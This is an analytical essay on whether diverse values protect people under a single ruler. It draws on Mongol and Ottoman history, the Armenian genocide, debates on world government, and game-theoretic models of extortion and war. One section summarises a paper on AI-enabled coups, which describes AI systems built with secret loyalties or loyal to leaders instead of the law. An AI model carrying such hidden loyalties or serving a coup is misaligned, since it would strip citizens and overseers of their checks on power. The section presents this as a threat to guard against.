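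But toleration is compatible with that belief. If heaven has given the world to one family, everyone has to obey that family, but nobody has to change religion. Brack describes how the Mongols demanded that other countries submit but accepted their gods, translating "Eternal Heaven" in their ultimatums as Deus, Allah or Tian, depending on the reader.

Some evidence also suggests that the Mongols saw their victims as sinners. In Juvaini's history, Genghis tells the people of Bukhara that they have committed great sins and that he is "the punishment of God". Some historians doubt that he made this speech. Atwood replies that another chronicler, Juzjani, had a similar story from his brother, who had heard one of Genghis's stewards describe the Mongols as a calamity sent by God.

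It is harder to show that this belief caused the conquests. Brack notes that scholars question whether the idea of a mandate from heaven was already in use during Genghis's lifetime. Even in the essay's footnote, his ambitions are at first limited to Mongolia and grow as he wins. If Atwood is right that the Mongols took success as the sign of heaven's favour, each victory would have strengthened the belief, but the belief would not explain the first victories. Genghis also had reasons to fight that did not depend on religion. He attacked Khwarazm, an empire in Central Asia and Iran, after its shah killed his ambassadors.

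The commenter is probably right about how the conquests began, but less right about how they continued. Once the khans believed the world was theirs, they could see a neighbour as a subject or a rebel, but not as an equal with whom they might share a permanent border.

### Conquerors compared with fanatics

One of the essay's authors had replied that "pure conquerors", unlike fanatics, don't want suffering for its own sake. They might also engage in moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that each considers an improvement.

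A story from the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty supports the author's argument. Around 1230, one of Ögedei's courtiers proposed emptying northern China of its people and turning the farmland into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Kitan scholar who had served Genghis, answered that the farmers could pay a fortune in silver, silk and grain. Ögedei let him set up a tax system to prove it, and the farmers stayed. It's hard to imagine this appeal to self-interest working on a fanatic, since the Nazis killed Jewish workers whom their own war industry needed.

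But Ögedei accepted the deal because the farmers had something he wanted. People with nothing to offer were in much more danger. When the Mongols took a city that had resisted, they often spared the craftsmen and killed many of the others. Atwood tells of an Islamic judge from Herat who tried a different argument, warning Genghis that his massacres would leave no one alive to pass on his fame. Genghis told the judge he lacked understanding and dismissed him from service.

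The Mongols also had motives besides conquest. According to their own chronicle, Genghis ordered his men in 1202 to kill every Tatar male taller than the linchpin of a cart, because he blamed the Tatars for poisoning his father. If he really saw himself as God's punishment, he also thought his victims deserved to suffer, which is one of the beliefs that make fanatics frightening.

The reply is still strong for the worst kinds of suffering. A conqueror who uses terror to make people surrender can stop once they have surrendered, and he gains nothing by torturing them for another thousand years. Someone who believes that unbelievers deserve eternal torment never has a reason to stop. The reply is weaker if the conqueror has rivals he cannot defeat. He may keep making threats for as long as they hold out, and he has to carry out some of them to make the rest believable. If technology made fates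 far worse than death possible, he could threaten those too.

The diversity of their subjects did not stop the Mongols. They withdrew from central Europe in 1242, after Ögedei died, and Egypt's Mamluk rulers defeated them in Palestine in 1260. By then Genghis's descendants were fighting each other, and the empire soon split into four states.

### How the Ottoman millets worked

In the Ottoman Empire, a *millet* was a religious community that managed many of its own affairs. The arrangements differed from place to place and were much less systematic than in the traditional story, in which Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, founded the Armenian millet in 1461 by appointing a patriarch to lead it. The patriarch only gradually gained authority over Armenians in the provinces.

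Leading members of the community usually chose the patriarch, but he could not take office without a *berat*, a diploma issued in the sultan's name. With it, he could appoint clergy, run churches and schools, collect church dues and judge cases about marriage and divorce. The sultan's government kept control of the army, the police and most taxes, including a special tax on non-Muslim men. When a sultan died, his successor had to renew every berat.

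| Matter | Who normally decided | Who could override them |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of patriarch** | Senior clergy and leading laymen | The sultan, who could refuse or dismiss him |
| **Marriage and divorce among Armenians** | Church courts | An Islamic court, if one of the parties went there |
| **Serious crimes and disputes with Muslims** | Islamic courts and the sultan's officials | The sultan |
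| **Taxes and military service** | The sultan's government | Nobody outside it |

This gave Armenians much freedom in daily life, but no way to stop the sultan. When Greeks rebelled in the south in 1821, the government hanged the Greek patriarch, Gregory V, at the gate of his headquarters, although he had condemned the rebellion.

In its nineteenth-century reforms, the Ottoman government promised Christians equality, and in 1863 the Armenians got an elected assembly to run their community. The empire adopted a constitution in 1876, but Sultan Abdul Hamid II suspended parliament in 1878 and ruled alone for thirty years. Between 1894 and 1896, soldiers, Kurdish irregulars and local mobs killed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 Armenians. The Armenians still had their own patriarch, schools and courts, but these could not protect them.

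### How a small leadership destroyed the Armenians

In 1908 a movement of officers and officials, the Committee of Union and Progress, forced the sultan to restore parliament. About a dozen Armenians won seats, and the largest Armenian revolutionary party worked with the Committee. For a few years, at least some Armenians had a small share of power, but Armenians were still vulnerable. In April 1909, during a failed attempt to reverse the revolution, mobs and soldiers killed between 20,000 and 30,000 people in and around the city of Adana, most of them Armenians.

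The empire then lost almost all of its European territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and hundreds of thousands of Muslim refugees fled to what was left. The Committee seized full control in a coup in January 1913. Its central committee and a few ministers now made the real decisions, above all Talaat at the interior ministry and Enver at the war ministry. These men were increasingly committed to a Turkish and Muslim nation, and they came to see the Christians of Anatolia as a threat to it. Parliament still had Armenian members, but it had little power left.

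The Ottomans entered the First World War on Germany's side in the autumn of 1914. Within a few months, Enver lost most of an army to the Russians and the winter cold, and the government blamed Armenian treachery. Some Armenians had joined Russian volunteer units, but far more were serving in the Ottoman army, which disarmed them, put them in labour battalions and later killed most of them. On 24 April 1915 the police began arresting Armenian community leaders in Constantinople. In late May, with parliament in recess, the cabinet issued a temporary law authorising mass deportation.

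Officials marched Armenians from all over Anatolia towards the Syrian desert. Gendarmes, paramilitaries and local bands murdered huge numbers along the way, and hunger and disease killed many others. About a million Armenians died, though estimates range from roughly 600,000 to 1.5 million. Krikor Zohrab, an Armenian member of parliament, knew Talaat personally. A gang murdered Zohrab that summer while the authorities were sending him east.

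A few officials tried to resist. Mehmed Celal, governor of Aleppo and later Konya, obstructed the deportations, and the government removed him from both posts. Many Armenians converted to Islam hoping to stay, but in the summer of 1915 Talaat ordered officials to deport converts as well. The millets had protected people who practised a different religion, but they did not help the Armenians once the leadership wanted to get rid of them as a people.

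In 1916, the government formally ended the old arrangement by abolishing the Armenian constitution and moving the patriarchate to Jerusalem. Most of the people the arrangement had covered were already dead or displaced.

### Did the European powers protect the Armenians?

The Ottoman Empire had powerful neighbours throughout this period, and several of them claimed to protect its Christians. In the 1878 Treaty of Berlin, the sultan promised reforms in the Armenian provinces and agreed to let the European powers supervise them. They presented him with a detailed programme in 1895, which he signed that October but never carried out. Some of the worst massacres took place that same autumn.

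The powers tried again before the war. In February 1914, under Russian pressure, the Ottomans agreed to put the eastern provinces under two European inspectors. The Committee's leaders had just watched the Balkan peoples win independence or territory with outside help, and many of them saw the plan as the first step towards losing Anatolia too. They cancelled it in December, a few weeks after entering the war. Djemal, another of the leading ministers, wrote in his memoirs that they had fought partly to get rid of the agreement.

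This suggests that foreign pressure made the Armenians look more dangerous without making them safer. But foreign protection had worked elsewhere in the empire. After massacres of Christians in 1860, France sent troops to Lebanon, and the European powers forced the sultan to accept a Christian governor for Mount Lebanon. The arrangement kept the area mostly peaceful until the First World War. Unlike Lebanon, the Armenian highlands were far from the sea, and Britain, Russia and later Germany each worried that a rival would benefit from any intervention there.

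Peace between the powers may also have limited what the government dared to do. Armenians were massacred in the 1890s, but the government tried to remove them altogether only when the empire was at war with three of the powers that were supposed to supervise it. Britain, France and Russia warned on 24 May 1915 that they would hold Ottoman leaders personally responsible, and the cabinet approved the deportation law within days. Because the three were already fighting the empire, they had little left to threaten it with. Germany had more influence but put its alliance with the empire first.

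The foreign powers gave the Armenians enough attention to frighten the Ottoman government but would not send the soldiers who could have stopped it. Having several independent powers therefore did the Armenians little good, and probably some harm.

### Toleration that one ruler can withdraw

Armenians and Turks already lived under one government, and that government organised the killing. The conflict probably wasn't mainly about ultimate values. Most leaders of the Committee of Union and Progress were not very religious, and they had worked with Armenian politicians who wanted many of the same modern reforms. But they could not accept that Armenians might have a claim to land the Committee wanted for a Turkish state.

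The Armenians had long been tolerated, but this didn't protect them, because their safety depended on whoever was ruling at the time. The same was true of the Buddhists in Iran. Both groups had influence at court for a time, but a new king or a coup could end that influence.

Armed force can also endanger a minority. The Ismailis' fortresses and assassins were among the main reasons the Mongols wiped them out. The Armenian revolutionary parties had enough weapons to defend the city of Van for a few weeks until the Russians arrived, but the government used that defence as proof of a general revolt. A minority would be safer with power it can use without fighting, such as a court that officials obey or a parliament that the cabinet can't ignore, but in 1915 the Ottomans had these only in law.

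## A liberal world government

The Armenians of the Ottoman Empire had their own churches, schools and courts, but no court or parliament could stop the cabinet when it turned on them. A liberal world government, the clearest proposed case of diverse values under a single controller, would try to fix this. People could worship and live as they liked, and if the rulers turned on a group, judges could overrule them and voters could remove them from office.

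A single controller, which Bostrom calls a "singleton", must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, but it need not govern much. If it were a superintelligent machine, people might hardly notice it in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and let people decide everything else. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would behave rigidly and keep expanding its powers, as large human bureaucracies often do. He hopes a good one could prevent arms races and stop one state or group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else.

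### Few rules, but a great deal of power

A world government that enforced only a ban on torture and threats of torture would still have to find every torturer and defeat anyone who protected them. Albert Einstein, who campaigned for a world government after the atomic bombings of Japan, wanted it to have sole control of offensive weapons. If computers could one day run minds that suffer, the government might have to inspect computers too.

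A short list of rules therefore limits what a government does with its power, but not how much power it has. A minimal world state and a world dictatorship could own the same satellites and command the same police, but they would differ in who gives the orders and who can refuse them.

Dante thought one person could safely hold this much power, because a universal monarch would already possess everything and so have nothing left to desire. Such a monarch could also keep the lesser kings within their borders. This is a reasonable argument about greed. A single ruler also reduces the risk of extortion, since he has no rival power to threaten or fear. But the argument does not address hatred, because a ruler who hates heretics will not be satisfied by owning their land.

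### Tyranny and uniformity

The best-known objection comes from Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), his ultimate ideal was still a world republic of free and equal citizens, so he objected more to arbitrary rule than to unity. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, was more sceptical, arguing in 1979 that a world government would pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of the states beneath it.

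Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, makes a different objection. He defends sovereign states as "a way of protecting distinct historical cultures", and he doubts that a centralised world order could accommodate today's range of cultures and religions. He thinks some orthodox religions survive only if they can keep themselves separate.

Kant and Waltz worry about power. A police force that answered to nobody would be dangerous even if everyone on Earth were Lutheran. Walzer worries about losing value diversity, and his objection would apply even to a kindly government that never jailed a dissident but sent every child to the same kind of school. A government can also be tyrannical without making people alike, as the Mongols were when they let their subjects keep their religions but massacred cities that would not submit.

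The two worries do overlap in the prediction of civil war. John Rawls, following Kant, expected a world government to be either a despotism or a fragile empire whose regions and peoples kept fighting for autonomy. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, feared that a world government without a shared sense of community would have to rule by authoritarian means. The international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau called such a state "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". In these arguments, diverse values make people hard to govern, and the government responds with force.

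Morgenthau cited a count of 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, of which 28 percent were civil wars. A common government therefore doesn't guarantee peace, though the count doesn't show that different values caused the wars. Most soldiers on both sides of the American Civil War were English-speaking Protestants, although they disagreed violently about slavery. A commenter on *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, argues more generally that conflicts between states might turn into conflicts between groups inside one state. These groups would have fewer tanks if the government controlled the weapons, but there would still be secessionists and terrorists.

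### Do many cultures need many states?

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill credited Europe's progress to its "remarkable diversity of character and culture". According to a recent philosophical defence of the nation-state that builds on Mill, moral and intellectual progress needs freedom and diversity, and separate nations supply both. On this view, a world state would put everyone under the same regulations and gradually make them alike, even if it left many decisions to local governments. It would also be so large that citizens would obey passively instead of taking part in politics. The European Union is offered as an early warning of these dangers.

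Cultural diversity doesn't seem to require many states, since people in Papua New Guinea speak more than 800 languages under one government. The ancient Greeks, by contrast, lived in hundreds of independent cities but shared a language and worshipped the same gods.

Nation-states have also greatly reduced cultural differences within their own borders. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire told France's revolutionary assembly that at least six million citizens did not know French, and he urged it to eliminate their languages. French schools later punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan. A border can protect the difference between France and Germany while each government removes differences on its own side. Much of this is already in the defence of nation-states, which describes the history of state formation as one group imposing its culture on others.

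The link is therefore common but not necessary. It is common because a people with its own state can run its schools and write its laws without the permission it would need under a world government. That permission might be generous. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because further schooling threatened their way of life. But the Amish needed the judges to agree, and later judges could overturn the decision. Independence gives a culture more security than a court ruling does, provided that the culture controls the state.

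Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, argues that a world government would have to trample on some diversity, because otherwise there would be no point in having one. This seems too strong. Preventing nuclear war would be a very good reason to have one, and few cultures would have to change for it. Some theorists even think small communities will need a global state to protect them from the homogenising effects of global markets.

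A ban on torture would also make the world more uniform. A community that can shut out outsiders can hurt its own members in private, so anyone who worries about deliberately caused suffering should want some outsiders to be able to enter.

### Madison's two arguments

James Madison addressed a smaller version of the problem in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. He made one argument about the diversity of citizens and another about dividing power among offices.

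In *Federalist* 10, Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights. He thought factions could not be eliminated without abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions. In a republic, the other voters can defeat a minority faction. A majority faction is more dangerous, and Madison thought a large republic was the best protection against it. A large republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone, and if it does, its members will find it harder to discover each other and act together. He wrote that a religious sect might take over one of the states, but the variety of sects across the union would keep it from taking over the national government.

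*Federalist* 51 is mostly about officials. Madison wanted each branch of government to have the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This could work even if every official belonged to the same church, because it requires only that officials want to keep the power of their own offices. Later in the essay he returns to the variety of sects and interests, which he says protects one part of society from another, whereas divided offices protect people from their rulers.

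The argument from variety is stronger for the world than for any country. The largest religion, Christianity, has less than a third of the world's people, and the most populous country, India, has less than a fifth. So a religious or nationalist fanatic could not win a fair global election with only the votes of people who share his religion or nationality.

Size also has drawbacks. Madison warned that representatives with too many voters would know too little about local conditions. Somin adds that voters have little reason to study politics because one vote almost never decides anything, and that they would find policy for the whole planet even harder to follow. He asks how well Americans would understand the problems of the Chinese.

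Diversity of values also does little to protect people whom the majority is willing to ignore. The first US census, in 1790, counted almost 700,000 slaves. Madison himself owned slaves. White citizens disagreed about religion, trade and much else, but most of them tolerated slavery, and the slaves had no vote.

### What would stop a fanatic

A liberal world government would have four main safeguards against a fanatic who leads an armed group, then runs for office and wins.

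| Safeguard | What it does | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly of force** | Defeats private armies | Concentrated power | The fanatic gains command of it |
| **Courts** | Free prisoners and strike down orders | Power divided inside the state | Officials ignore the judges, or the ruler appoints them all |
| **Divided offices** | Deny the ruler money, laws or troops | Power divided inside the state | One party captures every office |
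| **Diverse electorate** | Denies the fanatic a majority | Diverse values and a suitable voting rule | Opponents split their votes, or most groups hate the same people |

Only the diverse electorate is a case of diverse values, and it also needs suitable voting rules to keep out a candidate whom most voters reject. In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, sixteen candidates competed and the left split its vote among several of them. Jean-Marie Le Pen, the far-right leader, came second with about 17 percent. Jacques Chirac led with only about 20 percent, so a small shift would have elected Le Pen if the presidency had gone to the candidate with the most votes in that round. French rules instead required a second round between the top two, and the same electorate gave Chirac 82 percent of the vote.

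Diverse values also matter within courts and government offices. A judge needs both the power to refuse an order and a reason to use it. If the ruler and all the judges share one creed, even a fully independent court may approve every order. Personal ambition, which Madison relied on as a check, gives judges one reason to refuse, but an ambitious judge may not risk much for prisoners he despises.

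Unlike the other protections, the monopoly of force works by concentrating power. It protects people from a fanatical warlord but makes him far more dangerous if he becomes president. Some theorists would therefore concentrate as little power as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Wendt thinks a world state needs collective control over organised violence but could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and might not even have to abolish national armies. Thomas Pogge would give states final authority over some matters and a world government final authority over others.

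### Coups, with and without soldiers

The most direct way to get around the courts and voters is to seize control of the army, but this usually takes the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group would no longer need thousands of people to obey it. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI systems loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that later spread through the government and the army. Or a few people might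 have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at planning, persuasion or designing weapons.

A world government would be an especially attractive target for a coup, because one success could capture the whole world. Diverse citizens would be little protection against an army that didn't need them. A human army has some diversity because its soldiers come from different families and regions, and a few may refuse to shoot, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system would probably all refuse or all obey.

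Forethought mostly proposes internal checks. Developers and governments would agree on rules against using AI for coups and build AI systems that follow the law. Outsiders would audit those systems for hidden loyalties, and no small group would control enough military AI to overthrow the government. These measures seem sensible for any country. A world government would have to get them right before the first serious plot against it, because there would be no other states to learn from or to undo its mistakes.

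### Slow capture

A ruler can also take over gradually, by filling the courts with allies and using each emergency to gain new powers. Somin expects this even if a world government starts out as a federation with strict limits. He notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, and that constitutional limits tend to give way in a crisis. Those countries are still democracies, so centralisation isn't the same as tyranny, but it leaves more central power for a future tyrant to seize.

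Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its chance of becoming one within a century would be about 63 percent, not the 37 percent Somin gives, which is roughly its chance of remaining a democracy (0.99 to the power of 100). If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, the chance of dictatorship would be about 10 percent within a century and 63 percent within a thousand years.

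Nobody knows the true rate, and it may not stay constant. *Singleton* tentatively suggests that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic transition, and are unlikely to worsen severely after the first few generations of leaders. If so, a world government that states join slowly and voluntarily would have much better prospects than one that emerges from a world war.

Capture is not always permanent either. In 2017 Somin gave Poland as an example of weakening liberal norms, and its governing party was then bringing the courts under political control. Poland's elections still worked well enough for voters to remove the government in 2023 by giving the opposition a majority. However, Poland also had neighbours and European partners who kept criticising the political control of its courts.

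### No rival, refuge or example

The economist Bryan Caplan has done the most to develop the fear of a world tyranny that never ends. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He also warned that people who want a world government to manage global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe. In the book chapter behind the estimate, he puts the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 percent if it falls to one. Together the figures imply that he thinks the chance of a world government forming is at most one in five.

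Caplan admits that these numbers are guesses. The 25 percent covers world governments of every kind, including those that begin with conquest, so a liberal one should start with better odds.

Caplan's reasoning is more useful than the figures. Totalitarian states have usually ended or softened because a foreign army defeated them, because their people could see freer and richer countries, or because the dictator died and his successors wanted something else. Under a world government there would be no foreign armies or countries, so only succession would remain. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, a later version of Somin's essay, relays Caplan's worry that technology could also prevent change through succession, by prolonging rulers' lives and helping them screen possible successors for loyalty.

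Suppose that 200 independent democracies each have a 1 percent yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship. About 63 percent of them will do so at least once in a century, so the average person is no safer than under one world government with the same risk. But it's very unlikely that all 200 will be dictatorships at the same time, and the remaining democracies can help the others recover. If 2 percent of dictatorships become democracies each year, then in the long run about a third of countries will be dictatorships at any time. A world government would have no outside democracies to help it recover. If that cut its yearly chance of recovery to 0.1 percent, it would spend about 91 percent of its time as a dictatorship.

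The recovery rates are invented, and there are few good ways to estimate the real rate from history. Ancient Egypt is an imperfect example. A commenter on Econlib (2005) suggested it as a state that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure, but it went through several periods of divided rule, foreigners conquered it more than once, and no pharaoh could monitor every household.

*Singleton* proposes studying Tokugawa Japan, while cautioning that no isolated society of the past fits very well. The shoguns banned Christianity in 1614 and tortured many believers to make them renounce it. From the 1630s to the 1850s they allowed little contact with foreigners, and they kept the ban throughout. The government that replaced the shogunate also kept it at first, then dropped it in 1873 after Western protests. So isolation probably prolonged the persecution. But foreign powers had also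 helped cause it, because the shoguns acted partly from fear that missionaries were preparing the way for Spanish or Portuguese conquest.

Outside rescue is unreliable anyway, as the failure to protect the Tutsi in Rwanda showed in 1994, but it can work quickly. Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. West African states sent troops across the border in January, and he flew into exile within days. A liberal world government could intervene like this in any of its provinces, probably more dependably than neighbours who have to agree first, but there would be no outside state to intervene against the world government itself.

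The designers of a liberal world government could leave member states with enough weapons to resist the central government, as Wendt's version might allow. A member state could then shelter refugees, or march on the capital if the central government became tyrannical. It could also attack its neighbours or refuse to hand over a torturer of its own. By Bostrom's definition, the world would no longer have a single controller.

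## Threats between two powers, with a worked example

When two states can hurt each other and no authority stands above them, either can try extortion. A small example suggests that such threats depend more on whether each side counts the other's losses as its own than on a clash of values, which people often blame. The example is made up, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

### An extortion game

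Two neighbouring rulers, A and B, each care only about their own country's wealth. A demands 10 from B and threatens to devastate one of B's provinces if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost B 40 and would cost A 2 in soldiers' pay.

If B refuses, it loses 40 if A attacks and nothing if A backs down. A quarter of 40 is 10, so B should pay if the chance of an attack seems higher than one in four.

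But B has good reason to think the chance is lower. Once B has refused, attacking would leave A 2 worse off and gain it nothing. If the two will never deal with each other again, a self-interested A will back down, and B can foresee this. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the same point about a similar game and explains how a threat can become credible. Someone who expects to make many threats can build a reputation by carrying out the early ones. People will also punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off themselves. In the "ultimatum game", for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, and people typically reject unfair splits. A can also commit in advance, by making it impossible to back down or by ensuring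 that it would lose something if it did.

Suppose A does commit, for example by sending out an army with orders that nobody can cancel. B may still refuse, perhaps because B doubts the orders or has sworn never to pay. If B refuses with probability r, A's expected gain is 10(1 − r) − 2r, which is positive whenever r is below 5/6. Even if B refuses four times out of five, A gains 0.4 per threat on average, while B loses 34.

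If B were certain to refuse and A knew it, the threat would not be worth making. B therefore has a reason to commit to refusing, preferably before A commits to the threat.

### The same game with other values

Now suppose both rulers want the greatest total wealth for the two countries together. Moving 10 from B to A then makes no difference to either ruler, and an attack destroys 42. A can expect to lose 42r by making the threat, so A has no reason to make it.

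Alternatively, the rulers might agree only in the sense that Francis I and Charles V agreed about Milan, which each wanted for himself. The payoffs are then the same as at the start, and extortion works as well as before. Philosophers call such values "agent-relative" because they give different people different aims. Wanting the greatest total wealth is "agent-neutral". The argument that shared values bring peace requires agent-neutral values, and people who share a religion or ideology may not have them.

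Most people fall in between. If A cares about B's losses one-tenth as much as about A's own, receiving the payment is a gain of 9 and carrying out the threat is a loss of 6. The threat is then worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 60 percent, instead of 83 percent. If A gives B's losses half weight, the limit falls to about 19 percent. A little concern for the other side therefore does a lot to discourage extortion, even if the two disagree about everything else.

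Different values can also give people less to fight about. If one ruler cares only about a territory's mines and another only about its shrines, each can have everything they want, whereas two rulers who both wanted the mines would be competing for the same thing.

### Hatred and a single ruler

Suppose instead that A hates B and gets satisfaction worth 5 from the devastation. After the cost of 2, attacking leaves A better off by 3, so A no longer needs a commitment to make the threat believable. But attacking is still worth 3 to A after B has paid, so B has no reason to pay, and A attacks anyway.

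Both would still be better off if B paid A any amount between 3 and 40 and A held back. If B paid 10, for example, A would get 10 instead of 3 and B would lose 10 instead of 40. But nobody can make A keep a promise to hold back. If A can attack every year, B might instead pay 4 a year for as long as A doesn't attack. Even that would fail if A hated B enough to value B's pain at 45, because attacking would then bring A 43, which is more than B would pay to prevent it.

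A common authority that reliably punished attacks would stop both the extortionist and the hater. If A instead conquered B and became the authority, a self-interested A would take the 10 as tax and have no reason to spend 2 on devastation, while a hateful A would take the 10 and also devastate the province.

| Case | A's gain from receiving the 10 | A's gain from harming B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
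| **Two self-interested rulers, whatever their creeds** | 10 | −2 | A threatens if B refuses less than 5/6 of the time |
| **A gives B's losses one-tenth weight** | 9 | −6 | A threatens if B refuses less than 3/5 of the time |
| **Both want the greatest total wealth** | 0 | −42 | No threat |
| **A hates B** | 10 | 3 | A harms B whether or not B pays |
| **A rules both countries and is self-interested** | 10 | −2 | A takes the 10 and does no harm |
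| **A rules both countries and hates B** | 10 | 3 | A takes the 10 and harms B |

A sole ruler may still threaten his subjects to get things he cannot simply take, such as their labour. Leopold's men did this in the Congo.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War, like carrying out a threat, is wasteful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders would ever fight if both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, and both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

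More generally, suppose that A would win a war with probability p, and that the two sides would lose cA and cB by fighting, measured as shares of the prize. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. If war causes any loss, there is a gap between the two figures, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. The argument assumes that the prize can be divided and that leaders don't like gambling on all or nothing. It also assumes that they don't enjoy fighting for its own sake, which the hateful ruler does.

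Private information is one reason rational leaders may miss the bargaining range. They know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they have an incentive to lie about both. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A bluffing Russia would have given the same warning, so the Germans learned little from it. To be convincing, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its troops, and this can cause a war.

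In 1904 the Russians were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and revealing their plans would have spoiled the attack.

Private information can cause a war between rulers with the same religion and the same idea of a good life, as long as each wants the larger share. A common authority doesn't remove this problem either. Fearon compares it to the reasons people fail to settle lawsuits before an expensive trial.

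A more direct result of divided power is what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but at least one would have a reason to break it. He describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. They have the same preferences and understand each other perfectly, but there is no sheriff to enforce a peace between them. They also can't build trust through repeated dealings, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person will be killed.

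Commitment problems can also lead a declining state to attack while it is still strong. Suppose a province is worth 1 a year, and each ruler values every year at 90 percent of the year before, so holding the whole province forever is worth 10. Each side loses 2 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything. B has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. Attacking now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to B. If B waits, the most A can offer this year is the whole province, worth 1. From next year A can limit B to what B could then expect from a war, 3 − 2 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is worth at most 1.9, so B attacks.

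Both would be better off if B kept 60 percent of the province forever, which would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A. A can expect only 1 from a war this year. But A will be able to demand more next year, and no promise can change that. This happens in Fearon's model even though both sides know each other's motives, which never change. Agreeing about values would not help unless each ruler came to care about the other's share.

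Some disputes may be hard to settle because the thing in dispute cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince should become king of Spain. Fearon grants that such disputes could cause wars in principle, but he doubts that they often do, because leaders can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts. Clifton describes a version of this in which two countries agree to trust a computer simulation of their war and give the territory to the simulated winner, avoiding the losses of a real war.

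Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. This seems right, since a lottery can settle who gets the prize only if the loser has some reason not to go to war anyway. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, adds the "costs of peace" to the list. If two states have to keep large armies to deter each other, one war may look cheaper than decades of guarding the border. This problem again depends on the states being separate powers, and two states with the same creed could face the same costs.

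### Same goals, different beliefs

Even rulers who want the same outcome can fight if they disagree about how to reach it. Suppose two rulers, A and B, both want to save as many lives as possible in an epidemic. Each believes that their own plan would save 100,000 people and that the other's would save nobody. Fighting for control of the medical supplies would kill 20,000 people, and each side has an even chance of winning.

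Each ruler expects a fight to save 30,000 lives on balance. If they share the supplies equally and half the supplies save half as many people, each expects to save 50,000, so they should share. But their disagreement has turned a common goal into a prize, which puts them in the same position as Fearon's two states with their $100. If each is also certain of winning, each expects to save 80,000 lives by fighting, and no division of the supplies would let both expect to save that many.

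Extortion can return in the same way. In the first example, A had no reason to threaten B if both wanted the greatest total wealth. But if A believes the 10 would triple under its management, A expects the payment to add 20 to the total. The threat then looks worthwhile to A if the chance of refusal is below about 32 percent.

Fully rational people might not be able to go on disagreeing like this. Fearon cites John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same beliefs. He also cites Robert Aumann's result that rational people cannot have different estimates of an uncertain event if each knows the other's estimate and knows that both are rational. Rulers with a truly common goal would have no reason to hide evidence from each other, so they could pool it and would probably agree. Agent-neutral values therefore have a second advantage over a shared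 kind of self-interest, because they remove the motive for lying as well as for extortion.

However, each ruler would have to know that the other had the same goal, and someone who only wanted power would also claim to be saving lives. Aumann's result also assumes that both had the same estimates before they saw any evidence. Clifton warns that parties without shared starting estimates may have to bargain over whose estimates to use before they can bargain about anything else. They could ask a third party to make the estimates, if they can agree on someone to trust.

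### Sacred values and fanatics

Some people refuse to trade certain things, whatever they are offered. The essay on fanaticism calls these "sacred values" and gives holy sites, religious dogmas and racial supremacy as examples. If someone treats a city as infinitely valuable, nothing can make up for losing part of it, and offering compensation can seem like an insult. If two parties each consider sovereignty over Jerusalem sacred, there may be no division that both would accept.

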